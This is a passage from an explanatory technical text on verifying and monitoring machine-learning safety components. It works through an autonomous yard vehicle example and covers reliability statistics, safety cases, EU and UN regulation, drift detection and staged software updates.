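This is the source of the rule that a system that has run for some period without failure has even odds of running equally long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 10,000 more is only one in 11. A much stronger conclusion requires good reason to have trusted the system beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini then examined where that trust might come from. A good development process is weak evidence. If ten earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one fails is still one in 12. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 time units, while total testing time rose twelvefold. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings,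 which may not match reality. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but they concluded that it is still not enough to justify the trust required.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take over a million years to appear on one test unit and 114 years on 10,000 units. They also fitted a curve to the failure rates of a program as its developers removed six faults. From that curve, they estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

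Both papers are about conventional software. Fixing faults is even less dependable in neural networks, because retraining can introduce new errors anywhere. But the argument applies only to very low failure rates, roughly below one failure in 10 million hours. It is no reason to doubt a claim of one failure in 10,000 encounters, provided that the encounters are representative.

### Prior evidence

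Most engineers know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge but normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method considers every distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

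Suppose the yard engineers are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and want to be 95 percent confident that it is at most 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁵ if they are right and just above 10⁻⁴ if they are wrong. After n failure-free encounters, the odds in favour of the lower rate are

(0.9/0.1) × e^(0.00009n).

The engineers reach 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after about 8,300 encounters instead of 30,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that a fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing autonomous vehicles need to a feasible amount.

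For a claim of one failure in 10 million hours, however, the same reasoning only reduces the required testing from 30 million hours to 8.3 million, which would still take the yard fleet about 40 years. The engineers also need to start with some confidence in a lower rate than the one they want to show. If they are 90 percent confident only that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴, then in the worst case the true rate is either exactly 10⁻⁴ or just above it. A failure-free test is almost equally likely at both rates, so their confidence stays at 90 percent.

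The main objection is that somebody has to justify the 90 percent prior confidence. For a network, the usual grounds are weak, because reviewers cannot interpret the parameters and tests of an earlier version may not apply to the new one. An assessor who chooses the prior confidence to make the amount of testing feasible has not provided any evidence for it.

### Simulation and rare events

Testing can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this works when inputs are rare and each test is short. For a system with one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second, they calculate that reaching the same one-in-a-billion target would take 16 days of testing. They consider the approach of little use for flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

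The yard vehicle could benefit more if the engineers count encounters instead of images. It has about 12.5 encounters an hour, or 375 million in 30 million hours. If each simulated encounter needs 100 images at 0.05 s per image, 1,000 computers could process them all in about three weeks. The simulator also has the position of every person, so it can check the answers automatically.

Simulated encounters may not resemble real ones. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily a realistic one, and that engineers need a rigorous argument that the difference does not matter. If the yard engineers re-enact 300 simulated encounters with real people and the network responds as it did in simulation every time, the 3/r rule gives 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of encounters would turn out differently. Failures among that 1 percent could still far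 exceed the number the simulation was meant to rule out.

Engineers can also save time by testing rare, difficult encounters more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person crouching in the rain at dusk, the engineers would need 30 million ordinary encounters to see 3,000 such cases, but they can stage 3,000 instead. If the vehicle passes every test, its failure rate in these cases is below one in 1,000, so these cases contribute at most 0.0001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate per encounter.

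This is a good way to deal with a known weakness, but it depends on knowing how common the cases are. If crouching in the rain is ten times as common in November, its contribution to the remaining risk is ten times as high. The method also doesn't cover conditions missing from the list, because nobody can stage them.

### Moving the burden to a simpler mechanism

Engineers can avoid having to claim a very low failure rate for the network by relying on a simpler channel as well. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible for testing to support a failure rate as low as about one in 10,000 demands for the complex channel. For the simple channel, they consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, based mainly on analysis. Littlewood was less optimistic in his 1993 paper with Strigini. They expected proofs to give practically complete assurance only for small, well-understood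 problems, and said that no problem qualified at the time.

A network cannot take the role of the simple channel. Bensalem and colleagues think a perfect network is unlikely to exist for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the same assumption about self-driving software that relies on machine learning.

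For the scanner, the engineers can use the earlier tenfold rule, a form of conservative Bayesian inference that here starts from 95 percent confidence that the stop logic has no dangerous design fault. If it does have one, let λ be the unknown failure rate. After n hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ(n + t)))/(0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn)).

Whatever the value of λ, this probability is at least 98.7 percent for t = n and at least 96.4 percent for t = 10n. Without any testing, it would be at least 95 percent for any t. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior confidence, and the tests add a little.

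Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to use this in stages, which they call bootstrapping. The yard could run one vehicle for half a year, or 2,000 hours. If the stop logic never fails, the engineers can run five vehicles for a year, which adds 20,000 hours. If that year is also free of failures, the evidence would support running all 50 for about 13 months. The staff are exposed to some risk before the evidence is complete, but only from a few vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar staged policies for self-driving cars, in which the evidence for each stage must hold for a limited period.

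### What "provable" can mean

Some developers promise provable safety, and the term covers claims of very different strength. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish three kinds of guarantee:

- A deterministic guarantee rules out failures altogether.
- A probabilistic guarantee limits the probability of failure.
- A statistical guarantee limits the probability of failure with a stated level of confidence, because the limit is an estimate from samples.

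They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain, and know of no practical method for tight probabilistic ones. They therefore recommend statistical guarantees of the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The 30,000 failure-free encounters support a claim of roughly this kind, with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05.

Bensalem and colleagues want such a guarantee for a network together with a monitor that compares new inputs with groups of earlier ones. It would combine a bound on the errors within each group with a bound on how often new inputs fall outside all groups. They left this combination for future work, so the 2023 paper describes the guarantee without deriving it. They also note that a monitor that rejects every input would make any network safe, so a safety guarantee is of little use without a figure for availability.

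Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe automatic emergency braking as safe if it always keeps the car within a known set of safe states. Engineers can prove this deterministically for a mathematical model, but the real car has to determine its state from uncertain sensor data. Rueß and Burton therefore treat safety assurance as reducing uncertainty to an acceptable level.

Calling the yard vehicle's speed limit "provable" seems fair, because the proof depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as braking force and scanner range. The word would be misleading for the claim that the network detects people, because that claim depends on the test encounters resembling those in operation, which no proof covers.

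### A safety case for the yard vehicle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is sufficient. Its main advantage over a calculation alone is that a reviewer can see which assumptions each figure depends on.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases do not suit AI systems well, because they assume a specification, known ways of failing and a stable design. Developers of AI systems often discover what a model can do only after training, have no certain answers to check its outputs against, and may depend on a model that another company updates. The paper offers templates for AI safety cases, including some that argue a system is safe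 by comparing it with an existing one.

They write mainly about generative AI, and their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders. The yard engineers have an easier task in one respect, because they can check with a tape measure whether the vehicle stopped in time. They can also keep most of the traditional form by basing the argument on the scanners. Suppose they claim that, within its operating domain, the vehicle injures somebody less than once in a million operating hours:

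| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanners detect anyone in the lane or on the dock edge | Trials with test rods and the manufacturer's certificate | The windows are clean, and part of the person is in a scanner's plane |
| The vehicle stops before it reaches them | Stopping distances measured with full load, wet asphalt and worn brakes | No frost, and speed limits that suit each corner |
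| The stop function has at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | Hardware calculation | Technicians maintain it on schedule |
| The speed limiter has at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | Hardware calculation | Technicians maintain it on schedule |
| The network cannot affect the scanners, limiter or brakes | Circuit inspection and tests with deliberately wrong commands | Nobody changes the wiring |
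| Hard stops do not injure bystanders | Error rates of the network and monitor, and tests of the load | The yard stays like the one in the tests |

The two hardware figures add up to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the limit even if every such failure injures somebody. The network's errors add further risk, shown in the last row. With the scanners in place, an alarm from the monitor only has to slow the vehicle gently, so the engineers can leave false alarms out of this calculation. But an error that gets past the monitor and fallback causes a hard stop. At 0.0005 per encounter, that is about 25 hard stops per vehicle per year. If one in 10,000 of these stops injures somebody with a thrown crate, this adds about 6 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, and the total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ exceeds the limit.

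The engineers could try to show that crates hit somebody less often than that, but confirming even one in 10,000 would take 30,000 hard stops. It is easier to carry the crates in a closed cage so that they can't fall out.

The strongest argument against this safety case is that its figures cover only the dangers it lists. Suppose a mechanic lies flat in the lane, so low that no part of him crosses a scanner's plane. The labelling rule excludes him, so neither the network nor a monitor built from the same labels reacts. The vehicle will hit him even if all the supporting evidence is correct. If each vehicle meets such a person once in 10,000 hours, the risk from this danger alone is about 140 times the calculated total.

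At that rate, it would happen about 20 times a year across the fleet. The single vehicle in the first stage of the rollout would probably not meet such a person in its 2,000 hours, but the five vehicles in the second stage would do so about twice, which would probably reveal the danger. If it happened once in 2 million hours, it would nearly double the calculated risk, but the fleet would encounter it only once in ten years, so the tests and the first years of operation would probably not reveal it.

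The engineers can reduce this danger by requiring anyone who works on the ground to block the lane with a barrier first. They can also look for other omissions by asking the mechanics, the drivers and an assessor from outside the project how somebody could get hurt without crossing a scanner's plane. They still can't calculate the risk from dangers that nobody thinks of, so the safety case should present 7 × 10⁻⁷ as the risk from the listed failures and leave a margin below the limit for the rest.

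## Approval, monitoring and updates in service

An assessor who accepts the yard vehicle's safety case in June also accepts its assumptions, such as that the scanner windows are kept clean, maintenance is done on time and the yard stays like the one in the tests. By November, some of these assumptions may no longer be true. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the vehicle is safe enough now and that somebody will notice if it no longer is. European law is starting to require both, although several of the rules are not yet in force.

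### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand such a system's limits, notice anomalies, override its outputs and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

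Neither article contains a time limit or a failure rate. A yard vehicle with a red button and no scanner would have a way to stop, but nobody could press the button in time to save a person 6 m ahead. An assessor could object that this is not effective oversight, but would have to supply the numbers. Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap, and they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The main dates are now:

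| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The last row matters most for the yard vehicle. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that covers products with their own safety laws, so Articles 14 and 15 will not apply to it directly, but the Commission must add requirements reflecting those articles to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

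The Omnibus also clarified that AI that only improves convenience or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The evidence for placing the yard network at usage level D would therefore also help to show that it is not a safety component. That argument is weaker if the network's failure to detect a person can lead to a hard stop that throws a crate at somebody.

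Where the AI Act applies directly, types of system on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If retraining counts as a significant change, a manufacturer could keep the exemption by not retraining a system to correct a known weakness.

### The Machinery Regulation

External safety mechanisms are well suited to meeting some of the requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. The yard vehicle's speed limiter and scanner fit these requirements fairly well.

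The regulation is stricter when a learned component performs the safety function itself. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the two affected categories, which are safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine. Both include only those that ensure safety through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the manufacturer needs an independent body to assess them. The yard vehicle probably falls into this group if the network triggers the protective stop, but if only the scanner triggers it, the manufacturer can probably assess the vehicle without an independent body.

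The regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", as the commercial certifier Intertek (2025) notes. In another article, Intertek argues that the term may include networks whose parameters stay fixed after deployment, if their training lets them respond flexibly to new inputs. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "evolving", and Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading because it sells assessments. But fixed networks pose most of the verification problems described earlier, so manufacturers would be unwise to assume that the term excludes them.

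Four industry associations cited this uncertainty when they asked for a delay of at least 24 months. According to IBF Solutions, European trade unions objected that independent assessment is crucial for such machines, and the associations dropped the request from their updated 2026 paper without giving a reason.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) also defines a "substantial modification" as a change, which can be digital, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain additional protective measures necessary. If the yard's owner retrained the network without the manufacturer's involvement, the owner would have to check whether the retraining was a substantial modification. Retraining that the manufacturer had planned would fall outside the definition even if it made the vehicle more dangerous, so the manufacturer's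 own update procedure has to detect the added danger.

### UN rules for driverless cars and EASA's proposals

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation No. 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. New UN regulations normally enter into force at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so this one is unlikely to take effect before early 2027.

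According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk, using a safety case, credible tests and continuous monitoring in service. The rules rely more on this evidence than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer can therefore choose the external mechanisms that suit its vehicle, but two approval authorities may judge the same mechanism differently. A May 2026 working document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, still listed system updates, their thresholds and the practical side of in-service monitoring as topics for further work.

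Aviation has only proposals so far. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new issue of its guidance in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal is meant to build the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations and how they will detect drift and declining performance. It also suggests requiring more evidence where there is more reliance on the AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, which favours external checks. The paper gives no figures for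 how fast a pilot must be able to override the system or how often a monitor may fail.

### Counting alarms, interventions and near misses

The yard's safety case allows less than one injury in a million hours. The 50 vehicles run 200,000 hours a year between them, so even at the limit there would be only one injury every five years. If the engineers waited for injuries, they would learn far too late that the rate had risen. They need to count events that happen more often:

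| Event | Expected per 100,000 encounters | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alarm | 2,166 | More: a dirty lens or unfamiliar conditions. Fewer: possibly a defective monitor |
| Hard stop for a person whom the network missed | 50 | More: a less accurate network or monitor |
| Stop with less than 1 m to spare | 2 | More: worn brakes or people approaching faster |
| Remote operator takes over | 10 | More: blocked lanes. Fewer: possibly overworked operators |

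The first two figures come from the earlier examples, and the others are invented. The engineers should divide by encounters instead of weeks, because a busy December would otherwise look dangerous.

Thresholds for action also have to allow for chance. The fleet has about 48,000 encounters a week, so it can be expected to make about 24 hard stops for missed people. If the events are independent, a count of 40 or more would occur by chance in about one week in 580, or once in 11 years. That makes 40 a reasonable threshold. Ten indicators with thresholds set this way would trigger about one needless investigation a year.

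None of these counts would include a near miss with the mechanic lying in the lane, because nothing on the vehicle reacts to him. Staff need an easy way to report such events, and the operator should not penalise them for doing so. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only actual harm, so it does not require near misses to be reported.

### Data drift and concept drift

If hard stops become more common, the engineers need to know why. The cause may be data drift, in which the inputs change, as when the staff put on rain capes. It may also be concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. Suppose the vehicle's software also predicts whether a person beside the lane will cross. People standing at the east gate used to be waiting for lorries, but since the canteen moved to the other side of the lane, most of them are about to cross. The images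 look the same as before, so the software still predicts that these people will stay where they are, and it is now usually wrong.

Engineers can detect data drift without knowing the right answers. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the inputs into groups and compares each group's old share q with its new share p:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q).

If dark, medium and bright images made up 10, 60 and 30 percent in June and 40, 50 and 10 percent in November, the index is about 0.65. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.25 as a large shift, but this threshold is unrelated to safety. The network may perform well on dark images, and a small but dangerous change, such as a few people in rain capes, may hardly affect the index.

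To detect concept drift, a reviewer has to compare the network's outputs with correct answers. If the network is normally wrong in 0.2 percent of encounters, a reviewer who checks 10,000 random encounters should find about 20 errors, or about 40 if the error rate has doubled. An alarm threshold of 30 errors would detect the doubling about 95 percent of the time, with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. At 10 s per encounter, the review takes about 28 hours, which is practical once a month but too slow to prevent harm on the day of the encounters.

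Developers can address data drift by adding images of the new conditions and retraining. For concept drift, they first have to remove or relabel the old examples, because more data with the old labels would reinforce the mistake.

### When the evidence no longer holds

The engineers should decide in advance which changes invalidate part of the safety case and what restriction follows. Otherwise, managers will have to decide in the middle of a busy season, with every reason to keep the vehicles running. For the yard, the list might include these entries:

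| Change | Evidence that has lapsed | Restriction until new evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Misses double in the rain | The network's error rate | 2 m/s in the rain |
| Braking falls below 2 m/s² | Stopping distances | The vehicle stays in the depot |
| The yard opens a gate to the public | The limit to trained staff and drivers | No driving near that gate |
| A vehicle almost hits someone lying in the lane | The list of hazards | The fleet stops until barriers are in place |

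A restriction should rely only on evidence that still holds. At 2 m/s, the vehicle can stop within 2 m instead of 6 m, regardless of the network's output, and a sliding crate has a quarter of the energy. The lower speed is therefore a sound response to a less accurate network, but not to the last entry, because the vehicle would still fail to stop.

Some evidence can become invalid without any visible event. Small changes, such as new staff, repainted lanes and a replacement camera, may each seem harmless but together make the original tests unrepresentative. If the evidence expired after, say, one year, engineers would have to check its assumptions even if every indicator looked normal.

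### The Waymo school bus recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car driving around such a bus.

In a letter to Waymo that December, NHTSA cited 19 cases that the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported since the start of the school year. The district said that five of them had happened after Waymo updated its software to address the problem. It had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while pupils were arriving and leaving. Later that month, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars and told NHTSA that it had installed the corrected version in all of them by 17 November. The district recorded further violations after that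 date, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

The Austin evidence came from outside the company, including cameras on the buses. A car's own indicators may miss this kind of error, because nothing triggers an alarm when the software wrongly treats a manoeuvre as permitted. The case also supports restricting operation until the correction is shown to work. Keeping the cars away from schools at certain hours would have reduced the risk immediately, whether or not the new software worked. It would have cost some revenue and would not have covered bus stops elsewhere in the city.

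### Testing a retrained network

Suppose the yard's developers retrain the network with images of rain capes and get these results:

| Encounters | Share of all encounters | Errors of the old network | Errors of the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| People in rain capes | 2% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| People crouching | 1% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| All | 100% | 0.20% | 0.13% |

The new network makes about a third fewer errors overall but misses crouching people more than twice as often. Regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, should reveal this if the developers set an error limit for each situation. In 1,000 staged encounters with crouching people, they would expect the old network to miss about 23 and the new one about 60. In only 100 encounters, they would expect about two and six misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

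They should also examine every case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, since these cases may have something in common that the list of situations doesn't cover. Some of the test images must stay hidden from the people who train the network. Otherwise, after several updates, the network will perform better on the tests than in the yard.

An update can increase the demands on the scanner even if it makes the network more accurate. Suppose the old network mistook half the pallet stacks for people, so the vehicle slowed beside them. If people step out from behind a stack 400 times a year, the vehicle was already going slowly in about 200 of those cases. With a network that recognises pallets correctly, the vehicle passes every stack at full speed, and the scanner may have to trigger up to 200 more hard stops a year. As with the chemical plant's shutdown system, the engineers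 have to recalculate the risk with the new demand rate and set the monitor's threshold again.

### Shadow operation, staged release and rollback

In shadow operation, the new network runs on the vehicles and receives the same images as the old one but controls nothing, so engineers can test it under real conditions without exposing anyone to its errors. They compare the outputs of the two networks. If the outputs differ in 0.3 percent of encounters, the engineers have about 144 cases a week to review.

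The comparison cannot detect people whom both networks miss, or show how the vehicle would behave under the new network's control. For example, the extra hard stops beside pallet stacks would not appear, because the old network would still be slowing the vehicle down.

The next step is a staged release, starting with five vehicles. At the current rate, these would have about 19 hard stops for missed people in eight weeks. If the new network doubled the rate, there would be about 38, and the engineers could stop the release before the other 45 vehicles received the update. Eight weeks in summer would provide no evidence about rain capes or snow.

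The engineers also need a way to return to the old version (rollback). They should test it beforehand and carry it out only while the vehicle is standing still. The old network may no longer be suitable if the yard has changed or a technician has replaced the camera, so the engineers may have to lower the speed limit when they roll back. It is better not to update the scanner's software at the same time as the network. A joint update would alter the protection that makes a trial of the new network acceptable, and if hard stops then increased, the engineers could not easily tell which change was responsible.

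These procedures depend on the engineers controlling when the software changes. Lee and colleagues warn that another company's model may change without notice, so the contract for the yard network should let the engineers keep a fixed version and refuse updates until they have tested them.

### Learning during operation

A network that keeps learning in service would skip all these steps. TR 5469 allows such learning only at usage level D, where the component cannot affect a safety function. According to the introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, continuous improvement undermines verification and validation because the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers have tested.

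It adds that repeated common observations can shift a model away from rare but real cases. In the yard, 97 percent of the network's training data would be ordinary encounters, so it could get better at handling those while losing its ability to recognise crouching people. If it were trained on its own outputs as labels, every missed person would become another example of an empty lane. The 50 vehicles would also soon have 50 different networks, and a year without failures on one would be poor evidence about the others.

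The argument for continuous learning is that a fixed network becomes outdated. The yard network from June performs worse in November, and an update that needs weeks of testing may arrive after the staff have stopped wearing rain capes. The engineers can instead collect images all year, retrain the network separately and have a tested version ready for the next autumn. Until then, the lower speed limit in the rain protects the staff.

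The same restriction should apply to uncertainty estimates that update themselves from field data, if a safety function depends on them. A quiet month could make such an estimate too low just before conditions change. The engineers could let the estimate rise automatically but require a tested release before it is lowered. After a few bad weeks, the vehicle might then drive more slowly than necessary until somebody reviews the data.
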